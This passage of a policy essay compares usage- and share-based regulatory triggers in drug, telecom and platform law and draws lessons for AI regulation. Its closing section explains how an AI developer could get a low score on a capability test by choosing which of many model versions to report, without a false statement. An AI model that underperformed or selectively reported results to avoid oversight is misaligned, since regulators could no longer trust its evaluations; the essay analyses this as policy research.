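EU drug law does contain a trigger that depends on how many people take a medicine, but it protects rivers, not patients. People excrete medicines, sewage plants remove only part of them, and the rest can harm fish and other wildlife. Companies must therefore assess the environmental risk of each new medicine when they apply to sell it. EMA's *Guideline on the environmental risk assessment of medicinal products for human use* (2024) gives the formula for the first step:

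predicted river concentration = (daily dose × share of people treated) ÷ (wastewater per person × dilution)

EMA calls the share of people treated the "market penetration factor" and sets it at 1% by default. The formula assumes 200 litres of wastewater per person per day and a tenfold dilution when the wastewater reaches a river. It also assumes, cautiously, that neither the patient's body nor the sewage plant breaks down any of the drug. If the predicted concentration is at least 0.01 micrograms per litre, the company must carry out full testing.

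A daily dose of 2 mg just reaches the limit of 0.01 micrograms per litre. If 1% of people take it, the average is 0.02 mg per inhabitant per day. Each inhabitant's daily wastewater comes to 2,000 litres after dilution, so the concentration is 0.00001 mg, or 0.01 micrograms, per litre.

At a dose of 100 mg, the default 1% gives a predicted concentration of 0.5 micrograms per litre, 50 times the limit, so a company can avoid full testing only if fewer than 1 person in 5,000 would take the drug each day. Companies can replace the default with a figure based on how common the disease is and on how many days patients take the drug. For example, if 1 person in 1,000 has a cancer treated with 100 mg a day for five days in every four weeks, patients would take the drug on 65 days a year. On an average day, about 0.018% of people would take it, and the predicted concentration would be 0.009 micrograms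 per litre, just below the limit.

A company can't lower the figure by predicting weak sales, because EMA requires it to assume that every patient with the disease takes its product. Among the countries or regions where it wants to sell, it must use the one where the disease is most common. The trigger is hard to manipulate because independent researchers publish the prevalence of diseases. The company also does the calculation before the first sale, so regulators don't have to wait for use to grow.

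The drawback is that the formula uses potential adoption, not actual adoption. With the default share of 1%, a 1 mg drug has a predicted concentration of 0.005 micrograms per litre, so it does not need full testing. If 5% of people came to take it every day, the formula would give 0.025, well above the limit. Companies must update the assessment when they expect exposure to rise, such as when they add a new use. But if they relied on the default 1%, a new use at the same dose does not change the result, even if the share of people taking the drug is far above 1%.

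Some medicines need full environmental testing however few people take them. Drugs that act on hormones, and most drugs against parasites, can harm wildlife at concentrations below 0.01 micrograms per litre, so that limit does not apply to them. Companies must also check whether each active substance tends to persist in the environment and build up in animals, whatever the exposure. EMA thus uses adoption to decide which ordinary drugs to examine, and uses chemical properties for drugs that may be dangerous in tiny amounts.

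In full testing, the company measures the effects on algae, water fleas, fish and the microbes in sewage plants, and estimates a concentration that should do no harm. If the concentration predicted in the environment is higher than that, the company must refine the estimate and may have to test further. Any remaining risk leads to information on the label and measures to limit pollution, but regulators should not refuse approval because of it. The formula is crude, but this matters less because the consequence is mild.

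### The American version

The United States has a similar trigger based on production. Under FDA's *Environmental Assessment of Human Drug and Biologics Applications* (1998), a company takes the largest amount of the drug it expects to produce for use in any of the next five years and divides it by the yearly flow through the country's public sewage plants, which is about 121 billion litres a day. If the result is below 1 microgram per litre, the company ordinarily does not need an environmental assessment. This limit equals about 44 tonnes of the drug a year.

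The American limit is ten times the European one when both are measured in wastewater before it reaches a river, although the stated figures differ by a factor of 100. The FDA's figure already applies at that point, while Europe's 0.01 micrograms applies after a tenfold dilution and is equivalent to 0.1 before it. The FDA also assumes more wastewater per person. If 1% of Americans took 2 mg a day, they would use about 2.5 tonnes a year, roughly an eighteenth of the amount that requires an assessment. At the same level of use, the daily dose would have to be about 36 mg to reach the American limit.

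A company can easily count its production, but the FDA relies on the company's own forecast, and the company has a reason to forecast low sales. The forecast also includes only that company's products. If ten manufacturers each made 10 tonnes of the same drug, 100 tonnes would reach the sewers without any of them passing the 44-tonne threshold. The European formula avoids this problem because it starts from the total number of patients rather than one company's share.

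The FDA can require an assessment below the limit in "extraordinary circumstances" (*Environmental Impact Review at CDER*), such as when evidence shows serious harm to the environment at the expected exposure. It also asks for supporting data on drugs that affect oestrogen, androgen or thyroid hormones. The American system therefore also has an exception for potent substances, but it depends more on case-by-case judgement.

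### Drug scheduling and chemical relatives

Drug abuse poses a different problem for regulators because illegal sellers do not apply for approval or forecast their production. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule I, which covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Officials consider eight factors when they place a drug, including both what the drug can do (its potential for abuse, its effects and how strongly people become dependent on it) and how people already use it (the history, scope and duration of abuse).

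The government can schedule a drug because of its potential for abuse alone. It often schedules a new sleeping pill or opioid around the time of its approval, before anyone has abused it outside a trial. Actual abuse matters more in emergencies. If a new street drug poses an imminent hazard, the government can ban it temporarily after considering only the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The ban lasts two years, with a possible third, during which the government can gather the scientific evidence that takes longer to collect.

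Even an emergency ban names a particular substance, so chemists could avoid it by changing the molecule. Around 1980, underground chemists in California sold a modified version of the painkiller fentanyl. After the government banned that version, others appeared. Each was legal until officials identified and banned it, and each could kill at a tiny dose.

Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. The law treats a substance intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug and its effect is substantially similar or stronger. The effect can be the substance's actual effect or one that the seller claims or intends. The wording leaves some doubt about whether structure and effect must both be similar, but most courts have required both. Prosecutors can use the law against substances that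 were unknown when Congress wrote it.

This approach creates uncertainty because chemists can disagree about whether two molecules are substantially similar, and a jury has to decide between them. Sellers have also tried to get around the act by labelling drugs as bath salts or "not for human consumption". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law, but it makes cases harder to prove.

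In 2018 the government took a more precise approach to fentanyl by temporarily banning a family of related molecules, defined by specific changes to fentanyl's structure. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it belongs to the family, so nobody has to argue about similarity or prove its effects. But the ban also covers molecules that are harmless or might have become useful medicines.

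AI regulators would face the same choice. A rule could cover any model whose abilities are substantially similar to those of a model already under heavier duties, so that a developer could not escape those duties by training with slightly less computation. The European Commission already has a somewhat similar power to designate models below the compute threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. Alternatively, a rule could list the ways of deriving one model from another, such as fine-tuning or distillation, and cover every model made that way. That would be clearer, but it would also include a small translation program distilled from a powerful model, even if the program had none of the dangerous abilities.

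### How AI differs from a medicine

A medicine is a fixed molecule. The Vioxx that people took in 2004 was the same substance that Merck tested in the 1990s, so researchers could combine five years of evidence about it. Hosted AI models and the tools around them change often. A different molecule is a new drug, but AI regulators would have to decide how large a change requires new tests. The ICH requirement of 100 patients treated for a full year would also be awkward for models that developers replace within months.

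Approval also depends on a named use. Regulators can weigh the benefits and risks of Vioxx for osteoarthritis at a given dose, and a company that wants to promote another use has to run more trials. A general-purpose AI model has no named use, which would also make the European environmental formula hard to copy. EMA can use the number of people with a disease as an upper limit on how many will take a drug, but no comparable figure limits how many people might use a chatbot.

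Most strong medicines require a doctor's prescription. Doctors can refuse patients at high risk, although many kept prescribing high doses of Vioxx after its label changed. Each prescription also leaves a record of the drug, dose and date, which made the Californian and British studies possible. By contrast, most people sign up for AI tools without going through a professional. A pilot in Utah even lets an AI issue some prescriptions. AI companies keep detailed logs of what users ask, but the logs rarely show what happened to the users afterwards.

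One advantage of AI is that tests are cheap to repeat. By the rule of three, showing that an accident happens less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without one. No drug company could recruit 3 million patients for a trial, but an AI developer could run a short task that many times for $30,000 if each run cost one cent. However, the result would hold only for situations like those tested, and people who want to misuse a model will look for ones the developer did not try.

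## Telecommunications: rules that depend on market share

Telecommunications regulators have mostly tried to prevent overcharging, which a telephone company can sustain only if its customers have nowhere better to go. Economists call the ability to keep overcharging market power, and a company's share of its market is a rough guide to it. A medicine, by contrast, can injure a patient whether or not rival drugs are on sale.

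### Why share is a guide to market power

A standard formula gives the most profitable margin for a leading company, where the margin is the part of the price that exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit:

margin = share ÷ (buyers' response + (1 − share) × rivals' response)

Buyers' response is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Rivals' response is the percentage by which competitors then raise their output. After a 1% price rise, the leader's sales fall by the drop in total demand plus the output its rivals add. Dividing that loss, as a percentage of the market, by the leader's market share gives the percentage of its own sales that it loses. Its most profitable margin is one divided by that number.

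The table assumes a buyers' response of 1.

| Leader's share | Margin if rivals respond slowly (1) | Margin if rivals respond quickly (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 60% | 43% | 12% |
| 25% | 14% | 3% |

In both columns the margin rises with share, so share is worth measuring. But a company with 60% of the market and quick rivals has about the same market power as one with 25% and slow rivals, and a trigger set at half the market would cover only the larger company.

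### AT&T as a dominant carrier

In 1984 a legal settlement broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly. AT&T kept the long-distance business, and separate regional companies took over the local networks. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), continued to treat AT&T as a "dominant carrier", meaning one with the power to control prices. The definition had no numerical threshold, so the FCC had to judge which carriers qualified. Dominant carriers faced much stricter price regulation than their competitors.

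AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to slightly less than half in 1997 (FCC, 1999). Observers disagreed about how far it had to fall before deregulation made sense. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) set out the case for waiting until several companies of comparable size had emerged, since AT&T still had more than 70% of the market and no close rival.

AT&T's supporters looked at how fast rivals could respond. By the mid-1990s AT&T carried about 58% of interstate minutes but owned only 40% to 45% of the industry's capacity. Its three largest rivals had enough spare capacity to take over about a third of its traffic within three months. AT&T also gave the FCC an estimate that a 1% price rise would, in the long run, reduce its sales to households and small businesses by at least 10%. By the formula above, its most profitable margin would then be at most about 10%.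 Several regional telephone companies submitted an analysis disputing an assumption behind the estimate.

On 23 October 1995 the FCC reclassified AT&T as non-dominant, having concluded that the company no longer had market power in the interstate long-distance market as a whole. The decision freed AT&T's services from the price cap (FCC 1996). AT&T still had more than half the market, so a 50% threshold would probably have kept the cap in place for another year or two.

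### Europe's 25% test and its replacement

The EU did use a numerical threshold. Under a 1997 directive, regulators presumed that a company had "significant market power" if it held more than 25% of a particular telecommunications market in the area where it operated. Such a company had to meet all reasonable requests from other companies to connect to its network. National regulators could depart from the presumption in either direction, and were to consider other factors including the company's turnover, financial resources and control over access to customers (European Union, 1997). De Streel, in *The New Concept of "Significant Market Power"*, notes that the rules covered mainly four markets: fixed telephony, mobile telephony, leased lines and interconnection.

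A 25% market share alone was too crude a test for this purpose. If four mobile operators have 30%, 27%, 26% and 17% of customers, the presumption applies to the first three, although each competes with three others. It does not apply to a company with 20% of a national market, even if that company owns the only line into some villages.

In 2002 the EU adopted a new framework based on competition law. A company now has significant market power only if it is dominant, meaning it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. A regulator must review the market, impose duties on any company it finds dominant, and withdraw existing duties if it finds no dominant company. Market share still matters as evidence, because EU courts normally treat a lasting share above 50% as proof of dominance.

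The EU also added a test of whether a market needs special regulation. The market must have high and lasting barriers to entry, it must not be moving towards effective competition, and ordinary competition law, which punishes abuses after they happen, must be inadequate. The European Commission (2003) used this test to list 18 markets for national regulators to examine. By 2020 the list had shrunk to two. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecommunications regulators, reports that many member states still regulate the listed markets at least in part, probably because competitors cannot easily duplicate the connection to each customer's premises.

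The new approach still depends on how regulators define a market. Anyone who wants to call a mobile customer must go through that customer's operator, so regulators treated calls to each network as a separate market. Even an operator with 5% of subscribers therefore had a 100% share of the market for calls to its network. This made economic sense because small operators could overcharge other companies for connecting calls.

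Market reviews are also slow, and regulators may now wait up to five years before repeating one. A five-year period that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would still be running in December 2026.

### Cable television prices

American cable law shows how a percentage can switch regulation off. Congress deregulated most cable prices in 1984, with effect from the end of 1986. By 1992 the average monthly price had risen almost three times as much as consumer prices, according to findings printed in the U.S. Code (2023), and most subscribers had no second cable company to choose. Congress therefore let local authorities control the price of basic service, but only where a cable system did not face "effective competition". A system faces effective competition if any of these conditions holds:

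- Fewer than 30% of households in the area subscribe to it.
- At least two unaffiliated providers each offer comparable programming to at least half of households, and more than 15% of households subscribe to providers other than the largest.
- The local authority runs its own television service and offers it to at least half of households.

In 1996 Congress added a condition without a percentage, which applies when a local telephone company offers comparable television in the area.

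Suppose a town has 10,000 households, of which 6,000 subscribe to cable and 1,501 to satellite television. Price control ends because just over 15% of households use a rival, even though the cable company has 80% of the customers who pay for television. Under this rule, a real alternative matters more than the leader's share, much as it did in the FCC's decision on AT&T.

The 30% condition is harder to defend. A cable company may have few subscribers because people have good alternatives, or because it charges so much that most households go without. In the second case, the rule would free a monopolist from price control because its prices were too high.

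The percentages have not changed, but the FCC has reversed its presumption about whether cable systems face effective competition. It originally presumed that they did not, and a company had to prove otherwise for each area. By 2015 two satellite companies could reach almost every American home, and the FCC was granting nearly all of the cable companies' requests. That June it began to presume that effective competition existed. A local authority that wanted to keep its price controls now had to show that the conditions for effective competition were not met, which required figures on rivals' subscribers that it did not normally have. An appeals court upheld the change in 2017. As with the 1984 rule on automatic restraints in cars, the outcome depended heavily on what happened if nobody acted.

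### The 85% test for digital television

Congress also used adoption to decide when to end analogue television. It gave each station a second channel for digital broadcasts while the station continued its analogue ones. The government wanted the old channels back, partly for emergency services and partly to auction to wireless companies. A 1997 law set 31 December 2006 as the end of analogue broadcasting, but stations could get an extension in any market where 15% or more of households could not receive digital signals.

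Adoption was slow at first. GAO's *Additional Federal Efforts Could Help Advance Digital Television Transition* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that only about 1% of television equipment sold in 2001 could receive digital signals. It concluded that many markets were unlikely to reach 85% by the end of 2006.

The test slowed adoption. Most households had little reason to buy an expensive digital set or a converter while their old set still worked, and it would keep working until enough households had bought one. Stations kept both channels until then, so they had little reason to hurry households.

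Officials then argued over which households counted. The law counted households with digital equipment and those whose cable or satellite provider carried the local stations' digital channels. In 2004 Ken Ferree, head of the FCC's Media Bureau, proposed counting every cable subscriber as a digital household. According to the trade magazine TWICE, cable companies would receive the digital broadcasts and convert them for customers' existing sets. Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Commerce Committee, initially supported the plan. He thought selling the analogue spectrum was more important than making sure 85% of homes had high-definition sets.

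The count depended heavily on which households were defined as ready for digital television. In 2004, the United States had 109.6 million households with televisions. Only about 177,000 of them, or 0.2%, watched digital television through an antenna alone. About 15% of households relied entirely on an antenna, and the rest had cable or satellite. Counting all cable and satellite households as ready would have taken the country to about 85% almost at once, though most of them had bought no digital equipment. A household with cable in the living room would also have counted as ready even if its kitchen set used an antenna and would stop working after the switch to digital.

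Reaching 85% would still have left out 15% of households, or about 16 million. At a 2005 U.S. House hearing, a member complained that Congress had done nothing for these households and that their screens could go dark.

Congress replaced the test with a fixed date. In May 2005 House committee staff proposed 31 December 2008, and in October a Senate committee proposed 7 April 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The final law, signed on 8 February 2006, set the date at 17 February 2009 and provided up to $1.5 billion for converter boxes (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

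As the date approached, the government ran short of money for converter box coupons. The audience research firm Nielsen estimated in January 2009 that about 6.5 million households were not ready. Congress postponed the switch to 12 June 2009, when full-power stations ended their remaining analogue broadcasts.

Since 6.5 million was less than 6% of households, the country would have passed the old test by then. That doesn't mean the test would have worked, because the fixed date and the subsidy gave people reasons to get ready, and the FCC had meanwhile required new televisions to include digital tuners. The four-month delay shows that Congress still cared about readiness after it dropped the 85% figure. But a date that moves once by four months is far easier for broadcasters and shops to plan around than one that depends on a disputed count in each market.

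### Two rules for internet telephony

Around 2004, American regulators had to decide how to treat companies that carried telephone calls over the internet. The FCC required them to make it possible for police with legal authority to listen to calls and, separately, to connect emergency calls to 911.

The wiretap duty came from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which applied to telephone companies. Congress also let the FCC extend the duty to any service that was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if doing so was in the public interest. In March 2004, the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to cover internet telephony and broadband, because criminals could use them to avoid surveillance.

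The phrase sounds like an adoption trigger, and some companies read it as one. They argued that, to be covered, a service had to replace the telephone network for a large part of the public in a state. A House report in the legislative history gave them some support by using the words "substantial portion of the public". But the FCC (2004) pointed out in a proposal that the law refers to a portion of the telephone service, not of the public. It also argued that waiting until a new service was widely deployed would be "contrary to sensible policy", because adding wiretap equipment to a finished network costs much more than building it in from the start.

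The final order, the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), moved from a question about adoption to a functional test. A service qualifies if it replaces a significant function that an individual subscriber used to get from the telephone network, regardless of how many other people have switched. Broadband qualified because it replaced dial-up internet access, and internet telephony qualified because it replaced ordinary calls.

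The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order two to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The dissenting judge thought that the act exempted broadband as an "information service", but he had no doubt that internet telephony replaced a substantial part of telephone service, since it did exactly the same thing. The majority deferred to the agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, an approach the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. An agency that read an old trigger broadly to cover AI today would get less deference from the courts.

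The emergency-call duty had a more urgent cause, as several people had dialled 911 over the internet and failed to reach an operator. In the most publicised case, a Florida customer of the internet telephone company Vonage called about her sick baby and reached a recording, according to Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements* (2005).

The FCC reasoned in *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) that people whose internet phones do everything ordinary phones do will expect 911 to work too. It therefore covered services that allow real-time, two-way conversation, require a broadband connection and compatible equipment, and let users both make calls to and receive calls from the ordinary telephone network. Companies had the same duty regardless of how many customers they had.

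Both proceedings began in March 2004, which makes it easy to compare their speed.

| | Wiretap duty | Emergency-call duty |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Request from law enforcement | Failed 911 calls |
| FCC adopted the order | 5 August 2005 | 19 May 2005 |
| Order took effect | 14 November 2005 | 29 July 2005 |
| Time to comply | 18 months | 120 days |
| Deadline | 14 May 2007 | 28 November 2005 |
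| Adoption to deadline | About 21 months | About 6 months |

The emergency-call duty applied about a year and a half sooner than the wiretap duty. Both orders ended up using the same four-part definition of internet telephony, so the kind of trigger does not explain the difference. The FCC set a 120-day deadline for emergency calls, which it admitted was "aggressively short", because people could die in the meantime. Providers could also already buy a way to comply. The network operator Level 3 connected 911 calls for smaller providers, and one of its customers was using it to cover parts of 43 states. For wiretaps, the FCC had not yet settled what broadband companies must be able to do, and it left several other questions to a later order.

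The short deadline caused problems. Providers of portable services often could not tell where a customer was, so the FCC let them rely on an address the customer had registered. If a customer took the phone on holiday without updating the address, a 911 call could send an ambulance to their empty house. Providers also had to warn customers about the limits of 911 and get an acknowledgement, and were to cut off customers who did not reply. In August the FCC gave them another 30 days, as Mark (2005) reported in *FCC Extends VoIP E911 Notice Deadline*.

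When the main deadline arrived, the FCC expected companies that had missed it to stop marketing the service and accepting new customers wherever their 911 calls did not get through, but it did not make them disconnect existing customers. Limiting growth until a company complies is a useful middle course between a fine, which a company can treat as a cost, and a shutdown, which would leave customers with no telephone.

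A functional definition can also leave gaps. A service that let people call ordinary telephones but not receive calls from them did not meet the four-part definition, even though its users might dial 911. The FCC extended the 911 duty to such services in 2019.

### Applying market-share rules to safety

Market share is a suitable trigger for rules on market power because both are relative to rivals, but most safety risks are not. In the years after mid-1984, AT&T's long-distance minutes doubled while those of other carriers rose more than tenfold, according to share data from the FCC. AT&T's power to overcharge fell because its share fell, even though it carried twice as many minutes. If each minute had carried a small risk of injury, injuries on its network would have doubled while a share trigger released it from its duties.

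More competition can increase a safety risk. Suppose one company offers the only AI model that can break into well-protected networks, and then four others release equally capable models. With equal market shares of 20%, the five companies probably charge customers less, but an attacker now has five sets of safeguards to try and needs only one to fail. A rule that ended a company's duties once strong rivals appeared, as cable price control does, would end them just as the risk increased.

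A threshold based on the whole population, like the one in the Digital Services Act, does not release a service just because its rivals grow faster, but it still exempts small services. The FCC applied the wiretap duty to every broadband provider that runs its own network, partly to keep criminals from moving to less regulated providers. California's old threshold for AI-generated media exempted small tools, so anyone who wanted unmarked fakes could use one of those.

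Rules that cover every carrier also burden small ones. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy objected that the FCC had not properly analysed this burden, and the FCC rejected the objection. A market-share threshold would have spared small carriers, which matters more for expensive duties such as audits.

The FCC's argument that waiting raises the cost of compliance applies only partly to AI, because a company can update a hosted model for all its users at once. The argument is strongest for duties that affect how developers train their models or whether they publish the parameters.

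The functional test for internet telephony worked well because anyone could check it by making a call. A regulator could use a similar test for AI products with advertised functions, such as companions that offer emotional support or programs that screen job applicants. The test would be much less useful for an ability that the maker neither designed nor advertised, such as finding unknown software flaws, because confirming such an ability requires expert testing.

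## How firms stay below a threshold

Until 2019, an internet telephone service could avoid the American 911 duty by letting customers make calls but not receive them. A provider might have built such a service to save money or to escape the rule, and an outsider could not easily tell which. It is similarly hard to tell why any product falls just below a threshold. It may fall there for reasons unrelated to the rule, the firm may have changed it to fit the rule, as Japanese carmakers did when they made cars heavier, or the firm may have reported something untrue, as Volkswagen did. How easily a firm can change or misreport its product depends on who holds the data, how much the firm can shift, and who else could notice.

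### User numbers near 45 million

Under the DSA, each provider holds the user data and reports its own user count. The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to February 2024, 9% below the threshold, and the Commission said it was in touch with the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). In its next update, in August, Telegram gave no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels* reported that a Commission spokesman responded by asking for "a precise figure". Officials considered the missing number a breach of the law, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre began its own estimate, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*.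 Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* still used the same wording for February 2026, and Telegram was not among the designated services that November.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which users to count. Telegram accepts only that some "non-essential elements" of its service may be an online platform. Its public channels are the obvious candidates, while private chats fall outside the definition. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, point out that anyone can read a public channel without subscribing, so Telegram's count may not capture the channels' full reach. They also report that a member of the European Parliament cited independent research putting the true figure above 45 million. But an estimate of how many people open the app cannot easily separate those who read public channels from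 those who only message their friends, though Telegram has records that could.

Its failure to publish a figure is suspicious but proves little. The chat service Discord also publishes no figure and describes its user count as "well below 45 million", and few people accuse it of hiding anything.

The Commission does not have to accept a company's low user count. It designated Pornhub in December 2023 despite the lower count from the site's owner, Aylo. Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024) reports that Aylo has published a figure of 32 million for the six months to January 2024 and says it gave the Commission extensive data to support its figures. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) puts Pornhub "above 45" million, at least 40% more than Aylo's figure. Aylo has challenged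 the designation in court. The Commission has not published its decision, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two methods.

Stripchat, another pornographic site, joined the list on the same day as Pornhub and left it in May 2025, after the Commission determined that it had fewer than 45 million users. Either its audience shrank or the first count was too high, and again the designation decision is not public. The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat on the day it removed the site from the list and issued preliminary findings ten months later.

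Roblox, an online service where people play games made by other users, is evidence that firms don't always stay below a threshold when they could. It declared 46.6 million users and joined the list in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that only XNXX, listed at exactly 45 million, has a thinner margin. Roblox needed to cut its count by just 3.5% to stay off the list, and the rules probably allowed it to do so. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, reports that the EU's General Court accepted that the shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. If 48 million people open a site each month and 4 million of them leave after 10 to 20 seconds, a firm that counts visits from 3 seconds reports 48 million users, while one that counts from 30 seconds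 reports 44 million. Either firm could defend its choice in good faith, but only the first would face yearly audits.

Such choices matter only near the line. A firm with 180 million users cannot get below 45 million by arguing about seconds.

### Disputes over the count and over the rule

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, and only the traders' part is an online platform. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando counted around 30 million, based on the traders' share of its sales. Many product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, and Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the traders' information. The General Court therefore let the Commission treat all 83 million as having seen it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025).

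The firm therefore bears the consequences of missing data, which seems right, since it designs the pages and keeps the logs. If the Court had accepted an estimate based on sales, any shop that sells both its own and other traders' goods could have lowered its count by picking a convenient ratio. Zalando now publishes two figures, 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for traders' content. It has appealed, and if the Court of Justice accepted the second figure, the company would be far below the threshold.

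Zalando also challenged the rule itself, arguing that user numbers are a poor guide to risk and that the definition is so vague that some platforms will overestimate their users while others underestimate them. The Court replied that overestimates do no harm, because designation depends on passing the threshold and not on the exact number, whereas underestimates would defeat the law's purpose. That holds for a service with 80 million users, but one with 43 million that counts generously and reports 46 million has to pay for an audit every year.

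Amazon challenged only the rule itself. It published a figure above 45 million users and told the Commission in March 2023 that it did not dispute meeting the threshold. It argued that marketplaces do not cause systemic risks, so the heavier duties infringed its freedom to conduct a business. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court agreed that the duties interfere with that freedom, because they can be costly and force a company to reorganise its work, but it upheld the designation. Amazon reports 181.3 million users, so a recount would not have helped it.

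Firms have a reason to undercount their users even after designation, because the fee they pay for the Commission's supervision rises with user numbers. The Commission set the 2023 fees using one method for all services, based on data from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok sued. The Court accepted the use of outside data but annulled the fees, because the Commission should have set out its method in secondary legislation. It gave the Commission a year to do so, and held that "users" must have the same meaning throughout the DSA. The Commission appealed, and had not adopted a binding method by the end of July 2026, Garot writes.

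### Counting one feature of a product

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2026, but only for ChatGPT's search function. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's EU figures leave out every other use, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI can report this way because the DSA covers search engines but not chatbots. The Commission similarly designated WhatsApp because its Channels feature, which broadcasts messages to a wide audience, had reached 45 million users (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

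Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that ChatGPT decides by itself when a question needs the live web, so the company's settings affect how many search users it has. A smaller chatbot with 60 million users in the EU that searches the web at least once a month for 80% of them has 48 million search users and faces designation. If the developer makes it answer from memory more often and the share falls to 70%, it has 42 million and falls below the threshold. The developer might make this change only to save money, and nobody outside the company could show whether it was meant to avoid designation. ChatGPT is too far above the threshold for this to matter, but Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, expects unclear counting rules to decide whether some smaller and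 mixed services cross it.

### When firms decide whether a law covers them

A firm can most easily stay below a threshold when it judges for itself whether a rule applies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer who believes its managers still make the real decisions can conclude that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone.

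In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The missing audits did not show whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not use the regulated tools and others may have decided in good faith that the law did not cover theirs. The paper calls this result "null compliance".

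The published audits were suspiciously good. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected people from each group at more than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. The 80% threshold is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result could also reconsider whether the law covered its tool and publish nothing. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right. Uber similarly decided that it did not need a permit when it ran self-driving cars in San Francisco, but the public could see the cars.

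### Finding firms that adjusted

Economists can sometimes detect firms staying below a threshold without examining them individually. If a threshold has no effect, the number of firms should change smoothly with size, so that slightly fewer have 50 employees than 49. Researchers fit a curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, extend it across the sizes in between, and compare it with the actual numbers. More firms than predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above it suggest that some limited their size to avoid crossing it.

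The standard example is France, where firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a stricter procedure for mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees. From the size of the distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy between 1.3% and 3.4% of GDP, depending on how far wages could fall. These estimates rely on a model of how managers choose the size of a firm, but the drop is visible in the raw data.

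It is less clear what the firms were doing. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), economists at the French statistics office, compared tax data, where firms state their own headcount, with payroll declarations, which list each employee. The drop was large in the tax data and much smaller in the payroll declarations, so some firms that claimed 49 employees seem to have had more. For a regulator, this may be the most useful finding in the literature on thresholds, because it suggests a cheap check, comparing the number a firm declares with one it has to produce for another purpose.

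The method needs many firms and exact numbers, so it is poorly suited to the DSA. Only a few dozen services have anywhere near 45 million users, and those that just say they have "significantly fewer" provide no number that researchers can plot.

Looking for a cluster just below the threshold would work slightly better for training compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five should fall between 8 × 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. Chance alone would put ten or more there about 4% of the time, so ten would be some evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold, but seven would not. Public estimates of training compute are also too rough for outsiders to tell which models fall in that narrow band. Even a clear cluster would not show which developers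 had adjusted, because if ten models turned up where five were expected, five of them might have been there anyway.

### Scoring low on a capability test

A developer has more control over a test result than a platform has over its audience. The developer holds the model, often chooses the tests, runs them and keeps the records. It can also get a low score without making a false statement.

The simplest way to shift a score is to choose which result to report. The best evidence comes from companies that wanted higher scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and could choose which results to publish. A company could use the same freedom to report a lower score. If scores vary from version to version with a standard deviation of 3 points, the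 lowest of 27 will typically be about 6 points below the average. Reporting only that version, even honestly, would mislead a regulator who did not know about the other 26.

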